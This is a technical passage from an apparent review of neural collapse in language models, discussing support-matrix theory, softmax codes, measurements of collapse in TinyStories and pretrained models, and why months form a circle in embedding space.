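These results may seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that dogs and airplanes under a single label still formed separate subclusters after 1,000 epochs. Zhao and colleagues present their transient stage as an answer to the questions that such findings raised. But the difference isn't explained by Zhao and colleagues training for longer, because their transformers took 10,000 steps on the first language, one per epoch, while 1,000 passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take 100,000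 steps even in batches of 500.

The two results concern different parts of the geometry. The relation between "red circle" and "red square" is between labels, so it depends on the angles between class means (NC2), while the difference between dogs and airplanes under one label is variation within a class (NC1). Neither template can detect variation within a class, because both give every pair of inputs with the same label the highest possible similarity. Inputs labelled "red circle" might therefore still form small subclusters for dark and light red at the end of training, with little effect on either correlation.

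When features have a fixed length, any inequality in the angles between labels raises the loss, and training can keep reducing that inequality. But a small difference between two subclusters doesn't affect the loss if it is perpendicular to all the classifier vectors. Only a penalty on the size of weights or features would remove such a difference, perhaps very slowly.

Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. This experiment also concerned relations between labels, and its result was closer to that of the transformers. The two halves of each class were close early in training, and this closeness later faded but did not disappear, much like the hierarchy on ImageNet.

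### Networks that see most of their data once

Transformers trained on the artificial languages can come close to a simplex, but only after thousands of passes over the same few hundred or few thousand inputs. Language models usually train on most of their text only once. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists training past zero error, towards zero loss, among the requirements for neural collapse, and a model that is always trained on new text has little chance to reach that stage.

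Some evidence suggests that a real language model at least begins with broad categories. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) followed GPT-2 through its training and compared its predictions after individual verbs from two classes, verbs that take a recipient and motion verbs that take a destination. According to *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), a reply to that study, the predictions for the two classes diverged about 50 training steps before those for individual verbs within a class.

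The reply disputes what this order means, arguing that a model that stores only individual examples can look as if it learned the abstract classes first. Either way, the measurements are of predicted next-word probabilities, not distances between features. They show that broad categories come first, but not that they later fade.

Zhao and colleagues do not claim that stopping training during the semantic stage explains why language models have semantic geometry. They expect that training only on fresh data would change both the theory and the results, and they leave open when a network trained that way would be in a transient state. Testing this question with their artificial languages would take much larger vocabularies and models.

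## How shared next words give language models a graded geometry

Premise 3 is that the networks meet the conditions for collapse, one of which is that every input has a single label. Ordinary text doesn't meet this condition. The context "she fed the" may continue with "cat" in one place and "dog" in another, which gives one input two labels. The best a language model can do is give each word the right probability. A single context embedding then has to produce high scores for both words, so training pulls their output embeddings together.

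### Soft labels and the support matrix

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out the geometry that results. They merge all occurrences of the same context. If "cat" follows "she fed the" three times and "dog" once, the context has a soft label of 0.75 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0 for every other word. The training loss is then

−Σ_j π_j Σ_z p_jz log q_jz,

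where π_j is the share of the training text that context j accounts for, p_jz is the observed frequency of word z after that context, and q_jz is the model's probability for it. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the labels, which is 0.56 for this context. It would be zero only if one word always followed.

The soft labels are sparse because most of the vocabulary never follows a given context. The support matrix S records only whether each word ever follows each context. It has a row for each of the V words and a column for each distinct context, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred support matrix. If k words follow a context, the entries in its column become 1 − k/V for those words and −k/V for the rest. Centring removes no information needed for prediction, because adding the same number to all of a context's scores leaves the probabilities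 unchanged.

### Where the vectors end up

Like theorists of neural collapse, Zhao and colleagues treat features as free variables, so each distinct context has its own vector. They penalise the squared lengths of context and output embeddings, then shrink the penalty towards zero to approximate very long training.

The score gap between two words that both follow a context then settles at the logarithm of their frequency ratio, which is ln 3 (about 1.1) for "cat" and "dog". The gap between those words and all others grows without limit, because a probability of exactly zero would need an infinitely low score. This growing gap eventually dominates, so the directions of the vectors depend on which words follow which contexts and not on how often. Two contexts with the same set of next words converge to the same direction even if the words' probabilities differ.

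Zhao and colleagues find the growing part by minimising the nuclear norm of the score table, which is the sum of its singular values, under two constraints. In each column, all words that follow the context must have equal scores, and these must exceed every other score by at least 1. They use the nuclear norm because penalising the squared lengths of two sets of vectors amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of their table of inner products. If the solution has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the Gram matrix of the output embeddings becomes proportional to UΣUᵀ, and that of the context embeddings to VΣVᵀ.

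The centred support matrix always satisfies the constraints, with every margin exactly 1, but it doesn't always have the smallest nuclear norm. Zhao and colleagues prove that it has the smallest norm in a symmetric case, where every possible set of k words follows exactly one context. For other data, they give a numerical test that, if passed, confirms that the centred matrix is the solution. Otherwise the centred matrix is a proxy, and they conjecture that its geometry is close to that of the true solution.

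### Cat, dog, oak and fern

A vocabulary of four words is enough to see the effect. Suppose the training text has six contexts, two that allow a pair of words and four that allow only one:

| | she fed the | she watered the | the purring | the barking | the mighty | the feathery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
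| fern | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After centring, the singular values are √3, 1 and 1. The largest corresponds to the contrast between animals and plants, and the other two to the contrasts within each pair. In UΣUᵀ, the entry for "cat" with itself is √3/4 + 1/2 = 0.933, the entry for "cat" and "dog" is √3/4 − 1/2 = −0.067, and the entry for "cat" and "oak" is −√3/4 = −0.433. Dividing by 0.933 gives cosines of −0.07 within a group and −0.46 across groups. These cosines describe a nested simplex with α = 0.46. The centred matrix passes the numerical test, so these values are exact for free features.

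The table has the same pattern of ones and zeros as the table of properties for the canary, salmon, oak and rose, and the network that had to name those organisms ended with the same α. In both cases, the variance along each axis is proportional to its singular value.

Changing the contexts changes the geometry:

| Contexts | Cosine, cat and dog | Cosine, cat and oak |
|---|---|---|
| One for each word alone | −0.33 | −0.33 |
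| The same, plus one shared by each group | −0.07 | −0.46 |
| The same, plus ten shared by each group | 0.39 | −0.70 |
| One for each word alone, plus one for every possible pair | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the two shared contexts | 1 | −1 |

Removing the shared contexts restores the plain simplex, and so does adding contexts for the other four pairs, such as "she drew the" for "cat" and "oak". Soft labels therefore produce similarity only when some pairs of words share more contexts than others.

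The context embeddings are less intuitive. "The purring" is less similar to "the barking" (cosine −0.55) than to "the mighty" (−0.22). Because the output embeddings of "cat" and "dog" are close, a context that allows only one of them must point further along the small difference between them to achieve the same margin. The class means still group correctly. If all six contexts are equally common and the shared ones split evenly between their next words, the class means of "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.07, compared with −0.54 for "cat" and "oak". The "cat" and "dog" means are closer entirely because "she fed the" contributes to both.

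For large vocabularies, Zhao and colleagues suggest an estimate that takes less computation. It multiplies the centred matrix by its own transpose and skips the square root that UΣUᵀ requires. In this example it gives 0.2 and −0.6, which shows the correct grouping but makes it look stronger than it is.

### What the theory assumes

The theory requires at least as many dimensions as words (d ≥ V), but language models usually have far fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that a model with fewer dimensions keeps the d components with the largest singular values. A preliminary run on synthetic data supported this, though it used squared loss instead of cross-entropy.

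The analysis also uses a vanishing penalty as a stand-in for training. Theorists have proved that this gives the same result as training for certain convex problems, but this problem isn't convex. The analysis requires the loss to get very close to the entropy of the labels, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that state-of-the-art models don't reach this point.

One odd consequence of the limit is that a word seen once after a context, perhaps because of a typing error, puts the same 1 in the support matrix as a word seen there a million times. Frequencies presumably still affect the directions in a finite training run.

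### Small transformers and GPT-2

To test the predictions, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For a reduced version, they chose the most frequent five-word contexts, leaving about 400 distinct contexts and 104 words. They trained a four-layer transformer with 128 dimensions almost to the entropy bound, and its patterns of cosines closely resembled both the exact prediction and the centred support matrix. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar embeddings because similar words follow them. Among output embeddings, verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" were close together, as were adjectives such as "furry" and "clever".

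They also trained a 12-layer transformer with 256 dimensions on 100 complete stories, with 128 tokens and roughly 100,000 distinct contexts. The exact solution required too much computation, but the centred support matrix again matched the main structure. Both models have far less freedom to choose context embeddings than the theory allows, because a transformer must compute each embedding from the words. The agreement therefore supports treating features as free at this scale.

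Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested whether the singular vectors have recognisable meanings. They used larger reduced versions of TinyStories and WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. Individual components often mixed unrelated words. Grouping words by whether they were positive or negative on each of the five to seven leading components gave more recognisable groups, some of which were past-tense verbs, proper names, months or units of measurement.

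The four-word example suggests one reason. Its second and third singular values are equal, so one of the corresponding components may put "cat" and "oak" on the positive side and "dog" and "fern" on the negative side. That split has no meaning by itself, but it identifies each word when combined with the sign that separates animals from plants.

The same signs also linked contexts to words. One combination of signs grouped contexts such as "want to" and "have to" with infinitive verbs, and another grouped "was so" and "was very" with adjectives.

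The full support matrix for GPT-2 would have been too large to build, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis decomposed the model's output embeddings instead. They then projected the features of 500,000 contexts, taken from 50,000 short text sequences, onto the same components. Some sign combinations again formed recognisable semantic groups. This is evidence that GPT-2's embeddings contain such groups, but it doesn't test whether the support matrix produced them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis judged the groups by inspecting each one's 40 most typical words, which is a looser standard than comparing real categories with shuffled ones.

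### Unequal frequencies

Unequal word frequencies distort the simplex even when every context has only one possible next word. In *Imbalance Trouble* (2022), Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues derived the arrangement for unequal classes, known as SELI (simplex-encoded-labels interpolation). In SELI, the scores match the centred one-hot label matrix, which has one column per training example, so a frequent class has more columns than a rare one.

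Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe the case where half the classes have R times as many examples as the other half. The singular values are √R for contrasts among common classes, √((R+1)/2) for the contrast between common and rare, and 1 for contrasts among rare classes. Suppose "cat" and "oak" are nine times as common as "dog" and "fern". The singular values are then 3, 2.24 and 1, and the classifier vectors have these cosines:

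| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| cat and oak (both common) | −0.46 |
| dog and fern (both rare) | 0.06 |
| cat and dog (one common, one rare) | −0.38 |

The classifier vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "fern" than to the one for "cat", only because "dog" and "fern" are both rare. At R = 100 the cosine between the two rare words' classifier vectors rises to 0.56. Their class means move apart instead, with a cosine of −0.63 at R = 9, so classifier vectors and class means no longer align as NC3 requires.

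Zhao and Thrampoulidis present the leading components in this setting as concepts, but these concepts are about word frequency. Unequal angles therefore don't necessarily reflect meaning. A test that shuffles class names should swap words of similar frequency. Otherwise, common and rare words may look like meaningful groups.

### Words that become interchangeable

The last row of the table of contexts shows the opposite extreme from the simplex. When "cat" and "dog" follow exactly the same contexts, they get the same vector.

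In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) studied this effect in a network's input word vectors. Their artificial vocabulary has 1,200 words, divided equally into vegetables, dairy products and meats. Each of 1,000 classes is a random sequence of 15 such categories, and a sentence of that class contains a random word from each category in the sequence. "Butter" can thus replace "cheese" anywhere without changing the label. The network looks up a 100-dimensional vector for each word, joins the 15 vectors and applies a linear classifier.

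With only five training sentences per class, the network classified every test sentence correctly. All 400 words in a category had nearly the same vector, and the three categories formed an equilateral triangle. The labels were one-hot and balanced, and they did not identify the word categories. The vectors within a category became similar because the words played the same role in the inputs, and the categories were equally far apart because the task used them symmetrically.

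When word frequencies were more realistic, with the i-th most common word in each category having a probability proportional to 1/i, words of a category still pointed in the same direction, but common words had longer vectors. Test accuracy fell to 45%. Applying layer normalisation to the word vectors made the vectors within each category merge again and restored perfect accuracy. With 500 sentences per class, the network without normalisation also reached 100%. Laurent and colleagues prove that these arrangements are optimal when data is unlimited and the task has certain symmetries.

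Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, derives a more graded rule for output embeddings. It compares the full distributions of contexts in which two words occur, using the squared Hellinger distance

H² = 1 − Σ_x √(p(x) q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of context x given each word. H² is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for words that share no context. In the example with six equally common contexts, "she fed the" accounts for a third of the occurrences of each animal, so H² is 2/3 for "cat" and "dog" and 1 for "cat" and "oak".

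If a model predicts perfectly, H² lies between 1 − exp(−b²D/8) and 1 − exp(−B²D/8), where D is the squared distance between the two output embeddings. The constants b and B depend on how much the context embeddings vary in different directions. Two words therefore have identical embeddings exactly when their context distributions are identical. If no two words share a context, every pair has H² = 1, so there are no similarities to preserve. Reaching H² = 1 would also require an infinite distance between embeddings, which fits the unlimited growth in Zhao and colleagues' theory.

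When prediction is imperfect, the bounds on H loosen by √(ε/p), where ε is the prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer word, so they may be uninformative for rare words. In a simulation with 16 semantic groups, the rank correlation between embedding distance and context dissimilarity was 0.79.

Wang also points out that prediction alone doesn't determine the distances. Multiplying every context embedding by an invertible matrix A, and every output embedding by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all scores unchanged but can stretch the space. Distances in the stretched space still obey the theorem, but with different constants and possibly much wider bounds. In Zhao and colleagues' theory, the penalty on vector lengths removes this freedom.

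### Why months form a circle

Words can be similar by degrees without forming separate groups. Each month, for example, is close to the months before and after it, and December is followed by January. Researchers have found that language models represent the months as a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this circle to how often two months occur together in text, which depends mainly on the interval between them.

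The explanation builds on the earlier theory of word2vec, in which word vectors use the leading eigenvectors of a table of normalised co-occurrences. If the value for two months depends only on the interval between them, each row of the months' part of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair completes one cycle per year, and plotting one wave of the pair against the other places the months on a circle.

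A simplex is the special case where every pair of months co-occurs equally often. All the waves then have the same variance, and no circle stands out. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence instead falls roughly exponentially with the interval. With the year scaled to length 2, a fall-off of exp(−Δ/σ) at interval Δ gives the wave with n cycles per year a variance proportional to

2σ / (1 + (πnσ)²),

when there are many evenly spaced points. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over half a year, the yearly wave has about 3.7 times the variance of the half-yearly one.

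Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, with ripples from the faster waves. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as expected if co-occurrence depends on distance.

These curves also explain why a linear probe can predict the year from a vector. A few slow waves can approximate a straight timeline, and each faster wave improves the precision. When the number of components reached the number of years used for fitting, the probe fit those years almost perfectly, but its error on held-out years rose sharply. With fewer components, it predicted held-out years well. On a simplex, it would predict the same year for all of them.

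The circle of months doesn't depend on months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the opposite. A handful of seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The proof is for a vocabulary with many seasonal words, whose shared pattern produces eigenvalues that grow with the number of words. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months therefore barely affects the leading eigenvectors.

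The mathematics covers word-embedding models, but the match with language models is empirical. Language models can use context in ways the theory doesn't cover. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer.

### Contexts that occur only once

The main objection to the support-matrix account is that long contexts almost never repeat, so their columns in the support matrix have a single 1, like one-hot labels. The experiments on reduced TinyStories avoid this problem by selecting frequent contexts, with about 3,050 examples for 400 contexts. In the 100 complete stories, where contexts are six tokens long, the entropy of the labels is only 0.31, equivalent to choosing between about 1.4 equally likely tokens.

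Zhao and Thrampoulidis reply that a model learns to predict the next word at every position in a passage, so each of the passage's shorter openings is also a training context. For example, "She fed the" occurs often and has many continuations, even if a passage that begins with it is unique.

In their theory, however, unique contexts can overwhelm the shared ones. Suppose each of the four words has 100 unique contexts, and each group still has one shared context. The singular values become √102, 10 and 10, and the cosines are −0.329 within a group and −0.336 across groups, which is almost a plain simplex. Even if "she fed the" occurred a million times, these values wouldn't change, because each distinct context has only one column.

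This calculation assumes that the model can memorise each passage's continuation separately. A model that trains on each passage only once has little chance to do this. It instead learns to approximate the true distribution of next words, in which a passage about feeding a pet may be followed by either "cat" or "dog", even though the training text contains only one. Wang's theory uses that distribution directly, as an idealisation of training on enormous amounts of text.

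Real models also share what they learn between similar contexts, which models with free features cannot do, so "she fed the" and "he fed the hungry" can support the same next words even if each appears only once. The transformers in *Structure Before Collapse* learned semantic structure from shared inputs without shared labels, but lost much of it over thousands of passes through the same data. Repeating the same text many times should therefore push a language model back towards one-hot labels, if it has the capacity to memorise the text.

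## More tokens than dimensions: collapse measured in language models

Language models also break the condition of having at most d+1 classes for d dimensions. Every token is a class. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000, several times the number of dimensions in their features. Some pairs of tokens must therefore be closer together than others. But the differences could be tiny and the close pairs could be unrelated words, so unequal distances alone don't make the geometry semantic.

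### How unequal the angles have to be

The Gram matrix sets a lower limit on the inequality. For K vectors of length 1, its eigenvalues add up to K, and in d dimensions at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. It is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, which makes it K²/d. Subtracting the K ones on the diagonal and dividing by the K(K−1) other entries gives

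average squared cosine ≥ (K − d) / (d(K − 1)).

When d = K−1, the limit is 1/(K−1)², the same value as in a simplex. The table applies the formula to 29,233 classes, the number of tokens in the largest study of collapse in small language models. For comparison, the last column gives the cosine between a typical class and its nearest neighbour if all directions are random.

| Dimensions | Smallest possible root-mean-square cosine | Nearest neighbour, random directions |
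|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.48 |
| 256 | 0.062 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.13 |

In 64 dimensions, many tokens must be noticeably close to others because there is too little room to spread them out. But in 1,024 dimensions, even random directions leave a typical token more than 80° from its nearest neighbour. A wide model could therefore come close to equal angles without reaching them. If its related tokens have cosines well above 0.13, the cause must be something other than lack of room, such as the next words that their contexts share.

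### Softmax codes and the orthoplex

Lu and Steinerberger showed that the best vectors spread evenly over the sphere in the limit of infinitely many classes. Jiang, Qu and colleagues describe the optimum for any number of classes in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023). They fix the length of all vectors at 1 and divide the scores by a temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the worst-classified input dominates the cross-entropy loss. The optimal vectors then maximise the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the correct score and the highest wrong one.

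They prove that the best classifier vectors form a "softmax code", a set of K points on the unit sphere placed so that the smallest distance between any point and the convex hull of the others is as large as possible. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, so for three points it is the triangle between them. The softmax code is the simplex when there are up to d+1 classes, and a regular polygon in two dimensions. The number of dimensions needed for a given separation grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.

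To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 10 feature dimensions for the 100 classes. At low temperatures, the classifier vectors approached a softmax code. But networks that use weight decay instead of fixed lengths do not produce equally long, evenly spaced features when there are many classes. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, so the softmax code is an idealisation for them.

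Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* that, for d+2 to 2d classes in d dimensions, the softmax codes are exactly the arrangements in which no two points are closer than 90°. The orthoplex in the title consists of the points at +1 and −1 on every axis, like the six corners of an octahedron. Once there are d+2 classes, no arrangement can keep every pair more than 90° apart.

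Many arrangements meet this standard, and the temperature determines which has the lowest loss. That arrangement always consists of regular simplices at right angles to each other. Six classes in four dimensions can form two triangles in perpendicular planes, or a tetrahedron plus two opposite points. At very low temperatures, only the pairs at 90° add noticeably to the loss. The two triangles have nine such pairs and the other arrangement has eight, so the tetrahedron and two points have the lower loss. At high temperatures, the two triangles have the lower loss.

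The triangles and tetrahedra are not clusters of similar classes. Classes in the same triangle are 120° apart, further from each other than from the classes in the other triangle. For cat and dog to be as close as possible, they have to be in different triangles.

Language models have far more than 2d tokens. With more than 2d vectors in d dimensions, at least one pair must be less than 90° apart, and the form of the softmax codes is still an open question.

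### Which class takes which position

It now matters which class occupies which position, unlike in a simplex. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two feature dimensions on four CIFAR-10 classes, automobile, cat, dog and truck. The best arrangement is a square, in which each class has two neighbours at 90° and one class opposite. The classes can be assigned in three ways, depending on which one is opposite cat.

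All three assignments have the same loss in an unconstrained features model. Cat and dog ended up as neighbours in all five training runs, but this is only modest evidence that similarity guided the assignment, because two of the three assignments make them neighbours. The same result would happen by chance about 13% of the time.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Jiang and colleagues fixed the classifier vectors in each of the three assignments before training. Test accuracy was 89.95% with cat opposite dog, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two. Models therefore seem to generalise better when the assignment reflects the similarity between classes.

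This weakens premise 1, that labels alone fix the geometry. When classes outnumber dimensions, the labels can fix at most the shape of the arrangement, and the content of the inputs can determine which classes are close together. With four classes in two dimensions, though, two classes are either 90° or 180° apart. In a language model with 1,024 dimensions, the angles between classes could differ much less.

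### 230 models trained on children's stories

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan measured how far language models move towards collapse. They trained 230 transformers on 2.1 million stories from TinyStories, about 470 million tokens in total. The models had 64 to 1,024 dimensions, 1 to 12 layers and 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. Most of the models differed in size, weight decay and number of training epochs (one, three or ten).

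The data also violate the other conditions for collapse. A token occurs 16,000 times on average, but the standard deviation is over 32,000. More than half of the text sequences start with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma.

For each of the 29,233 tokens, Wu and Papyan averaged the features at all positions where that token comes next, then subtracted the average over all tokens. They compared measures of collapse with validation loss, the cross-entropy on stories held out from training. As models grew and trained for longer, several measures moved in the direction of collapse:

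- Variation within classes decreased relative to the distances between class means.
- The class means became more equal in length.
- The model's predictions on held-out text agreed more often with the nearest class mean.

All three trends coincided with lower validation loss. But the class means did not align with the classifier vectors, and making the models wider or deeper didn't change this. Unequal token frequencies alone would be enough to cause such a mismatch.

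The decrease in variation within classes is hard to interpret because Wu and Papyan's measure depends on the lengths of the vectors. The usual measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means. Wu and Papyan divide by the squared distance again, to give more weight to pairs that are hard to separate. Doubling the length of every vector leaves the usual measure unchanged but divides theirs by four. Class means got longer with width and training, so part of the apparent collapse may be a change of scale. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that this kind of measure had produced a spurious hundredfold trend with model size in an earlier version of the paper.

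### What average interference can show

Interference, the cosine between two different class means, bears most directly on whether the angles are equal. Its average fell as models grew and levelled off at about 0.001. In a simplex of 29,233 classes the average would be −0.00003, so the models may seem close to a simplex.

The average cosine can't show that the angles are equal, however. Abrahao points out that centred class means of equal length have an average cosine of −1/(K−1) in every arrangement, including a nested simplex. The average can differ from −1/(K−1) only if the lengths are unequal, so its decline is evidence about the lengths.

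Wu and Papyan also found that the relative variation of interference, which is its standard deviation divided by its average, rose with scale. They suggest that interference becomes concentrated in some pairs of tokens, which would fit a semantic geometry. But the ratio can also rise because the average approaches zero. Suppose the cosines are as even as possible at every width, and the average falls from 0.01 at 64 dimensions to 0.001 at 1,024. The standard deviation then falls from 0.125 to 0.031, yet the relative variation rises from about 12 to 31.

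Another of their measures, which they call hyperspherical uniformity, avoids this problem. It measures the relative variation of log(1/distance), where the distance is between two class means rescaled to length 1. For a small cosine c, log(1/distance) is about −0.35 + c/2, so its average is well away from zero and its variation mostly reflects the variation in the cosines.

This variation fell consistently as models became wider and deeper, so the cosines probably became more even with scale, although a few pairs could still have moved closer together. Greater evenness is unsurprising in wider models, which have more dimensions to spread the vectors across. The trend with depth is more informative because adding layers at the same width adds no dimensions.

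### Twenty-one copies of one model

Larger models have both lower validation loss and more even geometry, so a correlation between the two across all 230 models could be due to size alone. To control for size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 models with the same two-layer, 768-dimensional architecture for one epoch, changing only the random order of the data. For each measure, they computed R², the share of the variation in validation loss that a straight-line fit accounts for. They also estimated how often a random pairing of models and losses would give an R² at least as high (the p-value).

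| Measure | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the nearest class mean (NC4) | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of class means and classifier vectors (NC3) | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Equal angles (NC2) | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Variation within classes (NC1) | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Equal lengths (NC2) | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Even alignment across tokens | 0.00 | 0.98 |

With seven tests, a cautious threshold would be 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and only the first three measures meet it. These don't include equal angles, the defining property of the simplex. R² also doesn't show whether a relation is positive or negative. Across model sizes, the better models had more relative variation in their angles, whereas convergence to equal angles would reduce it.

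Wu and Papyan conclude that collapse may contribute to generalisation and not just accompany it. The test rules out model size as the explanation, but not other shared causes. For example, some data orders may make training more effective, which could both lower the loss and make the geometry more even. The paper also acknowledges that all 21 models were small and briefly trained.

### Homonyms and first names

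In an appendix, Wu and Papyan examine individual words in the most extensively trained model, which has 12 layers and 1,024 dimensions. They expected homonyms such as "bat" and "bank" to have short class means, because each mean averages over contexts with unrelated meanings. The class means of the 15 homonyms they list have an average length of 80.7, compared with 106.9 for all tokens. The means for "date" and "match" are longer than the overall average, although the caption describes all 15 as much shorter.

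Word frequency could also explain the difference. Abrahao found that in 14 other language models, frequent tokens tend to have class means closer to the overall average. Words like "light", "left" and "close" are probably more frequent than a typical entry in a list of 29,233 tokens, most of which are rare. A fair comparison would compare them with equally frequent words that have a single meaning.

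The second table lists 38 English first names. Their average interference with other tokens is between −0.008 and −0.005, compared with +0.0005 for all tokens. Wu and Papyan suggest this may be because names are distinct from one another and occur in different contexts from other words.

The figures can support only the second part of that explanation. Each name's value is its average cosine with all other tokens, and the 37 other names make up about 0.1% of those tokens. If "John" had a cosine of 0.5 with every other name on the list, its average would rise by only 0.0006. The names could therefore form a tight cluster without noticeably changing the averages in the table. Testing for one would require the cosines between pairs of names.

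### Two readings of the link with validation loss

The same problem affects hyperspherical uniformity, which is measured over 427 million pairs of tokens, most of them unrelated, like "spoon" and "yesterday". If every token had a cosine of 0.5 with the ten tokens most closely related to it, those pairs would add about 0.00009 to the average squared cosine. In 1,024 dimensions, that average cannot fall below about 0.00094, which is ten times the amount those pairs would add. A model could therefore score well on uniformity while keeping all its semantic neighbourhoods.

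The correlation with validation loss therefore has two possible interpretations. Collapse itself may help, so that better models treat all pairs of tokens more equally, including related ones. Or better models may spread unrelated tokens more evenly but keep related ones close. The second interpretation fits the theory of shared next words better. The measurements from the 230 models are consistent with it, but the averages don't establish it.

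To distinguish the two readings, one could compare the average cosine of related tokens, such as words with the same parent in WordNet, with that of unrelated tokens of similar frequency. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison between labels with and without a shared attribute. Across the 21 models, the difference should shrink as validation loss falls if the first reading is right. If the second is right, the difference should persist or grow, while the cosines of unrelated tokens become more even.

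### Measurements on larger models

Abrahao studied 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Using Wikipedia text and features from the second-to-last layer, Abrahao divided the total variance into three parts: variation between contexts with the same next token, variation between tokens in the same category, and variation between categories. The categories are ten clusters of class means. In a collapsed network, the first part would be zero.

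| Model | Same next token | Tokens within a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 87% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 80% | 13% | 8% |

The figures are for 24,000 to 26,000 tokens and are similar for about 500 frequent ones. Only GPT-2 XL differs much, with 28% of its variance between categories. The figures don't consistently rise or fall with model size. By this measure, none of the models is close to NC1.

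Abrahao rejects the view that this variation is unfinished collapse, and argues that the model needs it to store information about the context. The argument starts from a category with two tokens, such as "cat" and "dog". Their relative probability depends on the difference between their scores. It can therefore change between contexts only if the features move along the difference between the two classifier vectors. Abrahao proves that the variance of the features within the category is at least

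16 q(1 − q) I / R²,

where q is the average share of "cat", I is the information that the context gives about the choice, and R is the largest possible distance between the two classifier vectors. If both words are equally common and the context always settles the choice, the minimum is 2.8/R².

However, the variance within a category includes the distance between the class means of "cat" and "dog", which would remain even in a fully collapsed network. The theorem prevents a category from shrinking to a point, but the features for each token still can. Contexts with several possible next words better explain the variation within tokens, because they need features between the class means.

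The idea explains distances between related tokens better. In four of the models, Abrahao estimated how much the context helps to choose among the tokens in each category. The more it helped, the further apart those tokens' class means were. With more than ten categories, the rank correlations were between 0.58 and 0.85. Using parts of speech as categories, information measured in one model also predicted the distances in another, for all 12 ordered pairs of models. The departures from equal spacing are therefore systematic and seem to reflect the task, not the accidents of one training run.

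It is less certain how much of this structure is semantic. The real clusters are only 1.1 to 1.75 times as distinct as those formed by random points with the same overall covariance as the class means. This baseline is strict because meaningful categories would themselves shape the covariance. Untrained models had about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones.

In saved checkpoints from Pythia's ordinary pretraining, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within roughly the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the share fell from 20% after 1 billion training tokens to 8% after 21 billion, then rose to 12% after 1.3 trillion and ended at 11% after 4 trillion.

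The categories came from the final checkpoint, so structure could appear to return just because training was approaching that checkpoint. But in OLMo-2, parts of speech showed the same pattern, falling from 13% to 5% and then recovering to 8%.

The early peak and decline resemble those in Zhao and colleagues' artificial languages, but there the semantic structure did not return. Abrahao's share can also fall when variation between contexts grows, even if the angles between class means do not change, so the two measurements are not equivalent. Prediction kept improving through both the decline and the recovery, so better prediction does not consistently go with more or less category structure.

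## When a lower-dimensional arrangement beats the simplex

Premise 4 is that the simplex is the optimum. Zhu and colleagues proved this for free features followed by a single weight matrix, with a penalty on the size of both. But a simplex of K classes spans K−1 dimensions, so if there are several weight matrices in sequence, each must preserve all of those dimensions, which increases the penalty. An arrangement with fewer dimensions separates the classes less well but can have a lower total loss once the penalty is included. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that this happens when a network learns modular addition.

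### Numbers on a circle

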